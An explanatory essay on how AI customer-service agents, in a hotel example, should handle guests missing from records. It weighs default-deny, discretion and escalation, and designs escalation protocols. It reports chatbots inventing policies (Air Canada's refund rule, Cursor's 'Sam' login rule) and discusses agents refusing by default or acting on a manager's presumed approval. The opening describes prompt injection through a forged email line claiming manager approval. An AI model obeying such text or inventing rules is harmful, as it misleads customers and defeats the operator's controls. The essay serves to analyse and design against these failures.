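Unlike a help-desk worker, an AI agent can mistake something in a guest's email for an instruction, because a language model takes in both the email and the hotel's instructions as text. A forger could include a line, perhaps hidden from human readers, telling the agent that the manager has approved the stay. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Training makes models better at ignoring such lines but doesn't make them immune.

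Ordinary persuasion can also work. An impostor can plead, claim authority or invent an emergency, and if that fails, start a new conversation with an agent that doesn't remember the last one. If a chain runs the same model at 200 desks, a story that works at one will probably work at many others. Human clerks differ from each other, and they may recognise a face.

Default-deny protects against this only if something other than the model enforces it. If "no booking, no room" is only an instruction to the model, a well-crafted email can get the model to ignore it. The hotel can instead set up the software that issues room keys to require a valid booking from the reservation system. Then the model can't open a door without one, even if an email misleads it. Saltzer's other principles support the same approach. One is to check every access for current authority. Another, *least privilege*, is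 to give each program only the powers its job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong.

This is perhaps the best argument for default-deny in AI agents specifically, since it doesn't require anyone to know how persuadable a given model is. But an impostor can talk an agent that can create bookings into creating one, so the hotel has to take that power away. The agent then can't correct the record for an honest guest, even when the agency has just confirmed her booking. The argument is also stronger against guessing than for refusing, because an agent that can't issue a key on its own can still call someone who can.

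### Equal treatment and predictability

Suppose two guests arrive with the same kind of email from the same website, and neither is in the system. A default-deny agent gives both the same answer. An agent that estimates *p* will use whatever else it can observe, such as how fluently each guest writes, what their names are and how annoyed they seem. Some of this may be weak evidence of honesty, but much of it reflects education, nationality or confidence, and good liars are confident too. Even if the estimates were right on average, an honest guest could lose her room because she resembles people who forge bookings.

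A fixed rule also lets people prepare, which is much harder when the agent guesses. A traveller who knows that the hotel admits only guests in its own system can ring ahead to check, or book through a site that passes on the hotel's own confirmation number, as Priceline said it did. A refusal under the rule is also easier to dispute, because it depends on one fact. A guest who is told that there is no booking can try to show that there is one, but she has nothing definite to answer if the agent says that her chance of being genuine is 55 per cent and the threshold is 60.

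These are real advantages, but the rule treats people equally only to the extent that the records are complete. Since agency bookings go missing more often than direct ones, the rule turns away a larger share of legitimate guests who book through agencies. Missing records also make refusals harder to predict. The woman with the email thought she had met the hotel's requirements, and she could not have learned otherwise from her confirmation.

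### A rule for files applied to people

One objection is that Saltzer was protecting files, most of which come to no harm if they stay closed overnight. Turning away the woman at the desk, who has paid for a room, would harm her, and refusing people a pension or medicine they depend on can do much more harm.

A deeper difference is that one record creates an entitlement and the other only reports it. The list on a Multics file gave people permission to open it, so a colleague whom the owner forgot to add had no permission until the owner added the name. The hotel guest's claim comes from her payment and the website's promise, and the reservation system only holds a report of it, which may never have arrived. Default-deny follows almost automatically when the record creates the entitlement, as with a list of staff who may enter a server room, but refusing the hotel guest treats a failure of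 reporting as if she had no claim.

Defenders of default-deny reply that the hotel should keep the rule and improve its *enrolment*, the process that puts legitimate people and items on record before they need anything. A new entry helps later guests as well, whereas a guess helps one guest once and leaves the gap in place. The hotel can also create the entry during office hours, after contacting the agency, with better evidence than an agent has at midnight.

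Enrolment doesn't have to go name by name, either. On Multics, a file's owner could admit everyone on a project without knowing who they all were, because a project administrator decided who belonged to it. The hotel could similarly add a rule that admits anyone whose booking the agency's system confirms. The agency would then vouch for the woman with the email, and the agent would have much better grounds for refusing people the agency has no record of. This would solve the problem for many bookings that nobody passed on and many outdated records. It would help less when the agent looks up an existing entry under the wrong name, and not at all when the connection to the agency is down.

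The reply is also hard to reconcile with Saltzer's own starting point. If the designers of a large system always overlook some files, they will overlook some people too. Better enrolment can reduce the number of people missed, but not guarantee that it will be zero. Hospitals have accepted this by allowing break-glass access, an emergency override that is reviewed later. Saltzer himself allowed an exception where complete lists were too much trouble. Multics let an owner admit a whole project and then exclude one member. He acknowledged that this broke the rule against relying on exclusions, but he thought it clumsy to list every other member by name.

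Someone also has to put people on record. Saltzer warned that a single administrator who sets too many of the permissions quickly becomes a bottleneck, and that users get into habits that bypass the administrator and may weaken protection. He proposed letting users control more of their own permissions. That shortens the wait, but it also gives impostors more people they could trick into putting them on record.

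The Clorox case shows how serious this is, because a password reset is itself a kind of enrolment. The impostor asked the service desk to do what it exists to do for honest employees, which is to restore lost access. Better enrolment therefore moves part of the problem to another desk, where someone must again decide whether to believe a person who can't yet prove who they are. The move is worthwhile if that desk has more time and better evidence. After it was attacked, Transport for London got such evidence by making all 27,000 employees come to an office to reset their passwords. A hotel can hardly demand as much of a newly arrived guest as an employer can of its staff.

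Finally, the reply assumes that refusals prompt somebody to repair the records. At the resort on Kauai, the booking company's earlier failure came to light within days, as Saltzer's premise predicts, but nobody fixed the problem before the next traveller arrived. A hotel also has little reason to pay for better enrolment if it bears little of the harm from a false refusal.

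## The case for letting the front line use its judgement

However well a hotel enrols its guests, its records will miss some, and someone at the desk has to deal with them. Research on public officials offers an argument for letting that person decide. The argument starts from the observation that front-line staff already decide many such cases, because no rulebook covers everyone who turns up.

### How a worker's routines become the policy

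In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) grouped teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges as *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal directly with citizens and in practice decide how rules apply to them.

Lipsky thought that a thick rulebook could leave front-line workers a lot of *discretion*, meaning room to choose among responses where no rule dictates one. Most American welfare departments had encyclopedic regulations that changed constantly, so nobody could expect staff to follow more than the most basic ones. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose which laws to enforce, and against whom.

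Front-line workers also had to choose quickly. A legal-aid lawyer with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for only about a dozen of them. One observer of a criminal court found that it dealt with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. An officer breaking up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so arrests both people.

More money helps less than expected, because demand for a public service tends to grow with the supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough extra drivers to bring back the traffic jam. Even when demand holds steady, more money helps only a little. If a school with 300 pupils in classes of 30 hires another teacher, the average class still has about 27 pupils.

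A business that treated its customers this way might lose them. But a welfare agency loses little by serving people badly, because those who depend on welfare can't go elsewhere, and if they give up, other applicants take their place.

Under these conditions, workers develop routines to cope with their work. Lipsky's central claim is that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a law grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, but the clerks set aside any application with a document missing, then in practice the benefit is only for those with complete paperwork. Similarly, if a hotel's night clerk accepts printed confirmations but distrusts emails on a phone, that is the hotel's policy at night, though no manager chose it.

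### Why Lipsky thought discretion would survive

Lipsky gave three reasons why managers could not get rid of discretion. First, some situations, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger, are too complicated to reduce to instructions. Second, some situations call for a response to the particular person. The public wants a teacher to notice what an individual child could do, and a court to consider why someone broke the law. Third, discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the person in front of them can help, which Lipsky thought lent the welfare state some of its legitimacy.

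He did not think every public job needed much discretion. Officers on traffic duty or handling gun permit applications had little. He also recognised that people want officials to be both impartial and compassionate, and that reformers keep moving between the two. Some health planners wanted ambulance dispatchers to follow a set format, while others wanted to replace hospital admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems.

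The first two reasons apply directly to unregistered cases such as the woman with the email, because what she should get depends on details that vary from guest to guest.

### What overworked officials do with their discretion

Lipsky had little enthusiasm for how officials used this freedom. Much of his book describes how they ration their help. In Boston, rules required housing inspectors to make more than one attempt to reach people who had complained. Some inspectors learned to telephone when nobody was likely to be home, and after three failed visits they could drop the case. In one legal-aid programme, about 40 per cent of eligible clients who got an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some clients' problems may have gone away, but Lipsky thought other clients might have taken the wait as a sign that the lawyers would not help.

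Officials also favour easy cases. Lipsky cites the sociologist Peter Blau, who studied an employment agency that began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs. The counsellors then focused on people who were easy to place, at the expense of those who most needed help.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants discretion to protect people missing from the records, because their cases are usually the hard ones. Verifying the woman's story might take twenty minutes, during which a clerk could check in five other guests. If the hotel judges its clerks by the length of the queue, a clerk with full authority to give her a room may still send her away because that is faster.

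### Fitting rules to persons

Zacka (2017) describes this work in *When the State Meets the Street*, drawing on eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. The instructions he received on his first morning covered only clients who had an appointment and clients who wanted one. They did not cover the woman who came in with a question, or the man after her who wanted to use the photocopier and said the staff always let him.

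That same morning, the office had stopped taking walk-ins for help with heating bills. Most clients didn't know this, and many had taken time off work to come. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka first wanted to drop everything and help, and then to put the man in his place. In the end, Zacka said he was just doing his job. A few hours later, a case manager whose client hadn't shown up told Zacka to send her any walk-in he thought needed to see her. He now had some power to decide who got help that day, and he noticed that he could hide it by repeating that he was just doing his job.

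Zacka argues that public officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive to people's needs and respectful, and that these demands often conflict. Lawmakers can settle some of the conflicts in advance, but settling all of them would mean prejudging people whose circumstances they know nothing about. They therefore leave much of the weighing to the officials closest to each case. At the hotel, a clerk has to weigh the woman's need for a bed against the delay to the guests behind her and the risk to the hotel, and question her without treating her as a forger. How much each of these matters depends on how many rooms are free, how late it is and whether she has children with her.

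Officials under constant pressure tend to simplify this task. According to Zacka, some become indifferent and merely process people, some become enforcers who focus on catching cheats, and some become caregivers who put the client in front of them ahead of everything else. All of them may be honest, skilled and hard-working, so ordinary checks for misconduct or incompetence will not find the problem. Part of his remedy is for agencies to employ people with different leanings, because colleagues who see a case differently make each other notice what they would otherwise miss.

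### From the street to the system

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to machines and programmed formats, but some Dutch agencies were already well on the way to doing so. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how software took over the work at two of them, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

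| Stage | How an ordinary case gets its decision | Who has most of the discretion | Who can consider an unforeseen circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official assesses the person | That official | The same official |
| Screen-level | An official enters data and the software proposes or makes the decision | Increasingly, those who write the detailed rules and the software | Mainly officials who handle objections |
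| System-level | The software decides without staff | System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts | A specialised official, if the person complains or objects |

The officials who once awarded student grants often knew the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. By 2002 students were increasingly entering the data themselves.

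Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved during this process instead of disappearing. Somebody had to decide how the software would define vague terms in the law and which agencies' data it would use. The student finance system, for example, contained an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule can affect every student in the country, not just the clients of one official.

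Traffic fines show what this means for someone whose case the designers did not foresee. Before 1990, a driver who could show convincingly that a road sign had been missing could get the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. Under the new system, a camera recorded the speed and the number plate, and a computer sent out a fixed fine. The missing sign no longer made any difference, because the law did not allow for it and the collection agency could not consider it. Much like the hotel guest, the driver had a relevant fact that the system making the decision could not take into account.

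Bovens and Zouridis call this *digital rigidity*. They consider it a new form of arbitrary treatment, caused by ignoring people's circumstances rather than by an official's prejudice. They suggest hardship clauses, which let citizens point out circumstances the software doesn't cover, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at a citizen's individual situation on request. They would also publish the decision trees so that people could see how the software interprets the law. These proposals would restore a little of the judgement that Dutch officials long had to use when they considered, in every case, whether to apply their agency's internal policy rules at all.

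The same article also reports research that supports the other side. The legal quality of decisions rose considerably when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Adding a human to an automated process therefore does not guarantee that anyone will exercise judgement.

### Later research on digital discretion

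Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that automation had gone further. In 2014 computers made 77 per cent of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year, leaving about 1.1 million for officials.

Some unusual cases do reach a person under this arrangement. If a child was born abroad, for instance, the data may be missing or the rules too complicated to program, so an official decides. But this works only for difficulties the designers knew they had left out. If the software treats an unusual case as ordinary, the citizen has to spot the error and object.

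Correcting an error can be hard even then. The tax authority's figure for someone's income goes into a national database, which other agencies use to decide on benefits. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a code that an agency had withdrawn and could only add a note that it was wrong. The decision rules were so entangled in old software that even IT experts could not isolate them. A designer's choice could therefore affect a person's income for years without anyone being able to find that choice in the software.

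Other studies suggest that front-line discretion is more durable than this account implies. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that staff in such agencies still had room to interpret the rules, but that computers hid it from their managers. Zouridis and colleagues still expect discretion over individual decisions to keep shrinking in large agencies that make routine decisions, though they don't claim this about schools, courts or social work.

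The change is mostly bad for someone whose case nobody foresaw. She used to need one sympathetic official, but now she must know that she can object and find someone with the power to change the result. However, she no longer depends on whether the official likes her.

### Unequal treatment, by judgement and by rule

That last advantage is considerable. Under the old Dutch grants system, officials could give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

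Lipsky thought bias was built into this kind of work. Officials with too many cases have to sort people quickly, and society's stereotypes provide ready-made categories. The results then seem to confirm the stereotypes. If police watch black teenagers more closely, they arrest more of them, which appears to justify watching them. Officials also defend their habits by recalling a single memorable client, and they rarely hear from anyone who could contradict them.

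Lipsky cites a study of hospital emergency rooms in Chicago, in which black patients waited a little over three minutes longer than white patients. Most of the extra wait fell on people without an emergency who came at busy times. No one patient would notice so small a difference, but Lipsky calculated that for the 1,105 black patients in the sample, it would add up to 2,619 working days over a year. The study was observational, so it can't establish whether staff would have treated two otherwise identical patients differently.

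Fixed rules can also burden some people more than others, even when everyone applies them correctly. Lipsky points out that an appointment queue looks fair but is harder on clients who cannot wait for help. The agency where Zacka worked turned away everyone without an appointment, which was hardest on those who had given up a day's wages to come.

Default-deny has the same weakness, since agency bookings go missing more often than direct ones. Suppose a hotel chain has 1,000 genuine guests who booked directly and 1,000 who booked through agencies, and its system is missing 10 of the direct bookings and 100 of the agency bookings. Suppose also that, among guests whose bookings are missing, a biased clerk with discretion believes 80 per cent of those who booked directly but only 50 per cent of those who booked through agencies.

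| | Direct guests wrongly refused | Agency guests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny | 10 | 100 |
| Biased clerk | 2 | 50 |

The biased clerk turns away fewer genuine guests from both groups than the rule does, and the gap between the groups falls from 90 to 48. However, agency guests were 10 times as likely as the other group to be refused under the rule, and are 25 times as likely with the clerk. The clerk's bias is unfair, but bringing back the rule would deny rooms to 50 agency guests whom the clerk accepted.

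This result depends on the clerk using discretion only to admit people whom the rule would refuse. The head of department who noticed the student's car used discretion to deny the student something they might otherwise have received, and such discretion can leave people worse off than a fixed rule would. Whoever grants discretion can limit it to exceptions in the person's favour, but the clerk would still admit the impostors they believe.

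### Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

Rules don't cover every case an AI agent will meet, just as they don't for officials. But unlike the Dutch fines system, an agent that runs on a language model can read an explanation that doesn't fit any box on a form. A driver could send it a letter and a photograph of the empty signpost, and it could take both into account. In this respect it is more like Lipsky's officials than the software that replaced them.

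An agent also has less need to ration its time, because it can talk to the woman for twenty minutes while other copies of it check in the guests behind her. But the operator can easily recreate the old incentives. If a hotel rates its agent by how many conversations it finishes without calling the manager, the hotel should expect the same result as Blau's employment agency.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI agents. Zacka wants to leave decisions to the people who know most about the individual case. A night clerk can see the woman's luggage, hear how she answers an unexpected question and perhaps remember her from last year. An agent that has only her email and an empty search result may know little more about her than the designer who wrote its instructions. Lipsky's third argument is that discretion sustains workers' self-respect and clients' belief that someone can help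 them, which gives an operator little reason to grant it to software.

A hotel with several clerks has some of the variety that Zacka recommends, so if one clerk distrusts a guest, another may believe them on the next shift. A chain that runs one model at all 200 of its desks loses that variety. The model's judgement then works much like a rule in a system-level bureaucracy, but without a written version that anyone can read.

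On the other hand, an operator can present the same case to an agent a thousand times, changing only the guest's name, and count how often the agent gives the guest the room. This would be impractical with a clerk. If the decisions vary with the name, the operator can fix the problem at every desk at once. This could make an agent's discretion fairer than a human's, but only if the operator runs the test and acts on the results.

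An agent also has to recognise when its rules and records don't cover a case, and current models do this unreliably, as the people-search tests by Li and colleagues showed. Two well-known failures by customer-service bots raise the related worry that an agent may invent a rule to fill the gap.

### Air Canada and Cursor

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get a refund.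 An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It therefore found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

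The decision is a limited precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court. Air Canada referred to terms in its contract but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such terms could protect a company. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not involve a language model.

The second failure certainly involved AI. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" blaming a new login policy. Sam was a bot and there was no such policy. According to eWeek, one email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

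The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he later said the company had refunded the user who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails. A timing fault on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts. Nobody has published a figure for what the episode cost Cursor.

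### Judging a case and inventing a rule

Neither bot was exercising discretion, so these failures do not prove that agents should be denied it. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy that already covered Moffatt's question. If it had been using judgement, it would have recognised that the policy ruled out a refund and then considered whether Moffatt's circumstances justified an exception. Cursor's bot faced a real gap, because nobody had yet told it why users were losing their connections, but discretion could not supply a missing fact about the software. The bot should have said that it did not know and would report the problem.

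When an agent judges a case, it makes a decision about one person and leaves the rules as they are. The hotel's agent might tell the woman that it can't find her booking, but that her email is convincing, so it is giving her a room. If it is wrong about her, the hotel loses the price of the room. An agent that invents a rule makes a false statement about what the company has decided. If it told her that the hotel always honours confirmations from booking websites, she might rely on that again next month, and so might anyone she told.

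An invented rule can favour the customer, like the permission Air Canada's chatbot made up, or work against them. Cursor's bot invented a prohibition, which made a fault look like a deliberate decision. Customers who believe a policy is to blame have less reason to report a fault. Removing an agent's power to make exceptions does not solve this problem, since the agent can just as easily invent a reason to refuse.

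An operator can forbid an agent to invent rules and still let it use judgement. Software can often check whether a policy exists, for instance by requiring the agent to quote the relevant passage from the rulebook before it tells a customer what the policy is. The agent has no passage to quote for a judgement about a person, so the operator has to control such judgements by capping what the agent can give away and having it record each exception with its reasons.

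The line between an exception and a rule becomes less clear over time. Lipsky argued that judgements turn into policy through repetition, and an agent at 200 desks can repeat one many times in a night. If it accepts every guest with an email from a particular website, the hotel has in effect adopted a rule about that website, even if the agent honestly described each case as an exception. The record of exceptions lets a manager notice this and decide whether to keep the rule.

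## The case for passing the decision to a human

A manager who reads the record of exceptions learns about each one after the guest has gone up to her room. If the agent escalates, the manager decides before the guest can go up. Escalating takes up part of the night for both of them, so it is only worthwhile if the manager brings something to the decision that the agent lacks.

### What the manager can do that the agent can't

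The manager may have better information, such as a login for the booking website or the number of someone at the agency who answers the phone. Either could settle the matter, as when the front desk in Elliott's column called the agency and had it resend the booking. But this is a reason to give the agent more access, more than a reason to pass the decision to a human. If the hotel gives the agent the same login, the agent can look up the reference number itself without waking the manager.

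Giving the agent authority to create bookings is harder, since an impostor could persuade it to create one. Escalation lets the hotel withhold that authority and still give the guest a room, because the manager can create the booking. The new booking also corrects the record, so she won't have to explain again if she needs a new key on the second night.

The manager can also answer for the decision. The Air Canada ruling suggests that a company can be liable for what its software tells customers, so the hotel may be responsible whoever decides. But a named manager also has to give reasons and could lose their job. This works only if the manager actually makes the decision. If the agent sends a recommendation at 2 a.m. and the manager approves it without reading it, the manager's main role is to take the blame if the agent is wrong.

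Escalating can also help guests who haven't arrived yet. A manager who calls the agency finds out why the lookup came back empty, whereas the hotel may never learn the reason if the agent refuses the guest or makes a permissive guess. If three desks escalate guests from the same website in one evening, the hotel has good reason to suspect its connection to that website.

The cost comparison should include this benefit. At a 95 per cent chance that the guest is genuine, accepting her costs $15 on average and a review costs $20, so the agent should give her the room. Now suppose that one review in twenty leads the hotel to repair a fault that would have cost $200 in later mistakes. Each review then saves $10 on average, which reduces its net cost to $10 and makes escalating cheaper than accepting. The agent should now escalate whenever the chance that a guest is genuine is between 5 and about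 97 per cent, rather than between 10 and 93 per cent.

The extra $10 depends on somebody recording the cause and acting on it. It also disappears once the hotel knows about the fault, because later guests from the same website tell the manager nothing new. The hotel would then do better to tell every desk how to treat that website's confirmations until the link works again.

### The rule against fettering discretion

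English administrative law has long dealt with officials who apply a policy too rigidly. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, reported in 1971, a maker of industrial gases had spent over £4 million on metal cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Board of Trade, a government department, had a statutory power to make grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. Under the policy, the company could get no grant for the cylinders, however many it bought.

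In the House of Lords, Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. But the authority must be "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". An authority that refuses to listen *fetters its discretion*, meaning it has stopped making the choice Parliament gave it. The rule guarantees only a hearing, and the company still lost on this point because officials had considered what it had to say and kept to the policy.

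The rule binds public bodies that have a discretion to exercise, so it does not apply to a private hotel. A rule of this kind would not have helped the Dutch driver with the missing road sign either, because the law there left no room for an exception. But its reasoning fits the front desk well. The hotel's manager has the power to honour a booking that never came through, but can't use that power if the agent turns away everyone who isn't in the system.

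Lord Reid's condition also suggests which cases an agent should escalate. It should escalate the case of the woman with the email, because whoever wrote "no booking, no room" was not thinking of people who had already paid. It need not escalate a walk-in's complaint that tonight's rate is too high, since the hotel considered price when it set the rate. Escalating only the first kind of case would spare the manager many calls.

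Viscount Dilhorne, who sat on the same case, doubted the value of hearing applications that the policy was bound to defeat. The same doubt applies at the hotel if the manager always upholds the agent's refusals, because each call then delays the answer without changing it. Similarly, if the agent cannot depart from the policy, it can read the woman's email carefully, but somebody with the power to say yes still has to consider it.

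### What AI companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised in October 2026, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement where their instructions do not address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

Part of that judgement is knowing when to ask. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to identify which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example of a mistake is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that in the new version the model should now check when it expects people might not endorse their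 own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

At the front desk, the agent gains little by asking the woman questions. It already knows what she wants, and she can't tell it whether the hotel will agree. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The developer here is the hotel, or the firm that built its agent, so an exception to the hotel's rule has to come from the developer.

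According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, the model may consider what a user would decide after more thought, but it should not treat this prediction as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. By that standard, an agent that issues a key because the hotel manager would surely agree has substituted its prediction for the manager's decision. The new Spec also bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation, so the agent could not ask a second agent to create the booking instead.

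The hotel can still let its agent admit such guests. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a hotel cannot assume that an agent will ask when it should.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. If the deploying company's instructions don't cover a case, Claude should lean towards helping within the spirit of those instructions. On long tasks it carries out alone, it should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as asking a human a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

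Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is stricter. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

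If no manager can be reached, Microsoft's draft seems to leave the woman without a room, while Anthropic's constitution leaves more scope for a reversible step, such as giving her a room for one night. OpenAI's Spec is harder to classify because it asks for both judgement and fidelity. Failing a task also differs from escalating it, because an agent that stops and tells nobody has in practice refused the woman.

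### Deny or transfer?

Companies that write instructions for every possible user can't say who is on duty at a particular hotel, so each operator needs its own instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop, airline and telephone company. Each simulation gives the agent a database, a set of tools and a written policy, and a second AI model plays the customer. The instructions follow a common pattern, in which the agent denies requests that go against the policy and transfers the customer to a human only when the request is outside the scope of the agent's actions.

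An unregistered guest could fall under either half of that rule. Suppose the hotel's policy is to check in only guests who have reservations. The agent finds no reservation for the woman, so giving her the room would break the policy, and the agent should deny the request. But the agent also has no tool to confirm a booking with the website or enter a prepaid stay, so her request is outside the scope of its actions, and the agent should transfer her to a human. The first reading relies on the closed-world assumption that a reservation missing from the system doesn't exist, and the rule doesn't specify whether the agent should make that assumption.

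The problem can arise before the agent has worked out what the customer wants. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, turned the τ²-bench policies into flow charts and had a second model check the agent's progress through them. All three charts begin with identifying the customer. The checker accepts the customer's word about what they want, but accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them. At a hotel that worked this way, the woman's email would establish that she wanted a room, but a tool result would have to confirm that she had booked one.

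Kang and colleagues also sort the τ²-bench tasks into two kinds: tasks where the agent must refuse and tasks where it must make a permitted change. They have no separate category for tasks where the right answer is to hand over to a human. When the agent should refuse, an unnecessary transfer may leave the database in the same state as a refusal, so checking the database alone cannot show which one the agent chose.

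Their results show why the missing category matters to unregistered guests. On the airline tasks, GPT 5.4 working alone succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts where it had to refuse, but only 43 per cent where it had to act. Adding a safeguard that checked each proposed change raised success to 100 per cent where the agent had to refuse, but only to 44 per cent where it had to act. An operator who adds such a safeguard gets an agent that refuses very well, but learns little about whether the agent would have called someone for the woman with the email.

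Clearer instructions would remove much of the ambiguity. The hotel could tell its agent to deny a request when an established fact, such as a ban under the guest's name, rules him out, and to transfer the request to a human when the answer depends on a fact the agent cannot check. The agent would still have to recognise which situation it was in, and an agent that transferred every doubtful case would escalate too often.

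### The parts of an escalation

Suppose the woman arrives at 11.40 p.m. and the agent decides to escalate. The hotel has to settle six things that the instruction "contact a supervisor" doesn't cover.

| Part | A version likely to fail | A version that could settle her case |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent passes on | "Guest has no reservation" | Her email, the searches it ran, what it could not check, and how many rooms are free |
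| To whom | "A supervisor" | The duty manager's phone, then a named deputy |
| With what authority | Can view the reservation system | Can create a booking and approve a free night |
| By when | As soon as possible | Midnight |
| What the guest hears | "Please wait" | Who is deciding, by when, and what happens if nobody answers |
| If nobody answers | Not specified | A default that the hotel chose in advance |

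*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) offers one design for most of these parts. CHAP is a draft standard for the messages that people and agents exchange when they share work. Each job takes place in a workspace with a list of members. A program called the coordinator checks that the sender of each message has the authority to send it, passes the message on and adds it to a permanent log.

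The agent's message to the manager can be enough to determine the outcome. If the agent reports that the guest has no reservation, the manager starts from that conclusion and may never ask how the agent reached it. In CHAP, an agent's draft or recommendation can cite the tool results behind it, so the manager could see that the agent searched for one surname and never reached the agency. The agent can also attach a confidence score, but Shahid and colleagues make no claim about what a given score implies, so the manager should not read 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the guest is genuine.

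The message also has to reach somebody. An agent told to contact a supervisor but given no contact details can only refuse, guess or look for them on its own. CHAP's membership list gives each person an identifier and a role, so the hotel can assign the case to a particular manager. This works only if the list is current. If the duty manager left in March and nobody updated the entry, the escalation fails because of another missing record.

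The hotel needs to take the same care in deciding what each member of staff can approve. A night porter who sees only the same empty search result may be kind to the woman but can't give her a room. Shahid and colleagues describe a customer-support case in which an agent proposes a credit above a set limit and a human reviewer raises it. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to join the decision. The hotel could similarly let the duty manager approve a one-night stay without a colleague but require a second person for a week.

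In CHAP, the reviewer can approve the agent's proposal, reject it, change it, decline to decide or pass it further up. If the manager cuts a proposed four-night stay to one night, the log can keep the original, the change, the reason and a label such as "agency link". The hotel can count those labels to find the gaps its escalations have exposed. The log also shows who decided and on what evidence, though Shahid and colleagues leave organisations and their regulators to judge whether such a record is enough.

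The deadline should depend on the guest's alternatives. One sample task in the CHAP paper is to reply to a customer whose order arrived broken, and it is due about 46 minutes after it is assigned. That is reasonable for an email but a long wait for a guest standing in a lobby. If the hotel across the road stops taking guests at 12.30, an answer at 12.45 would help her much less than the same answer at midnight.

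Meanwhile she needs to know what is happening with her request. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the deploying company's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The agent could tell her that it can't approve the room itself, that the manager has until midnight, and that she may want to ask another hotel to hold a room. It should not tell her that the manager usually says yes unless it has evidence for that, because it would be inventing policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

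### What happens when nobody answers

If the manager hasn't replied by midnight, the woman still either gets a room or doesn't. An agent with no instructions for this moment will probably keep waiting until she leaves, so the hotel will have refused her without anyone choosing to. If the software instead releases the key when time runs out, the hotel will have accepted her, again without anyone choosing to. Every escalation that can go unanswered therefore has a default of refusal or acceptance, and the hotel should choose that default as carefully as it would choose a policy of refusing or accepting everyone.

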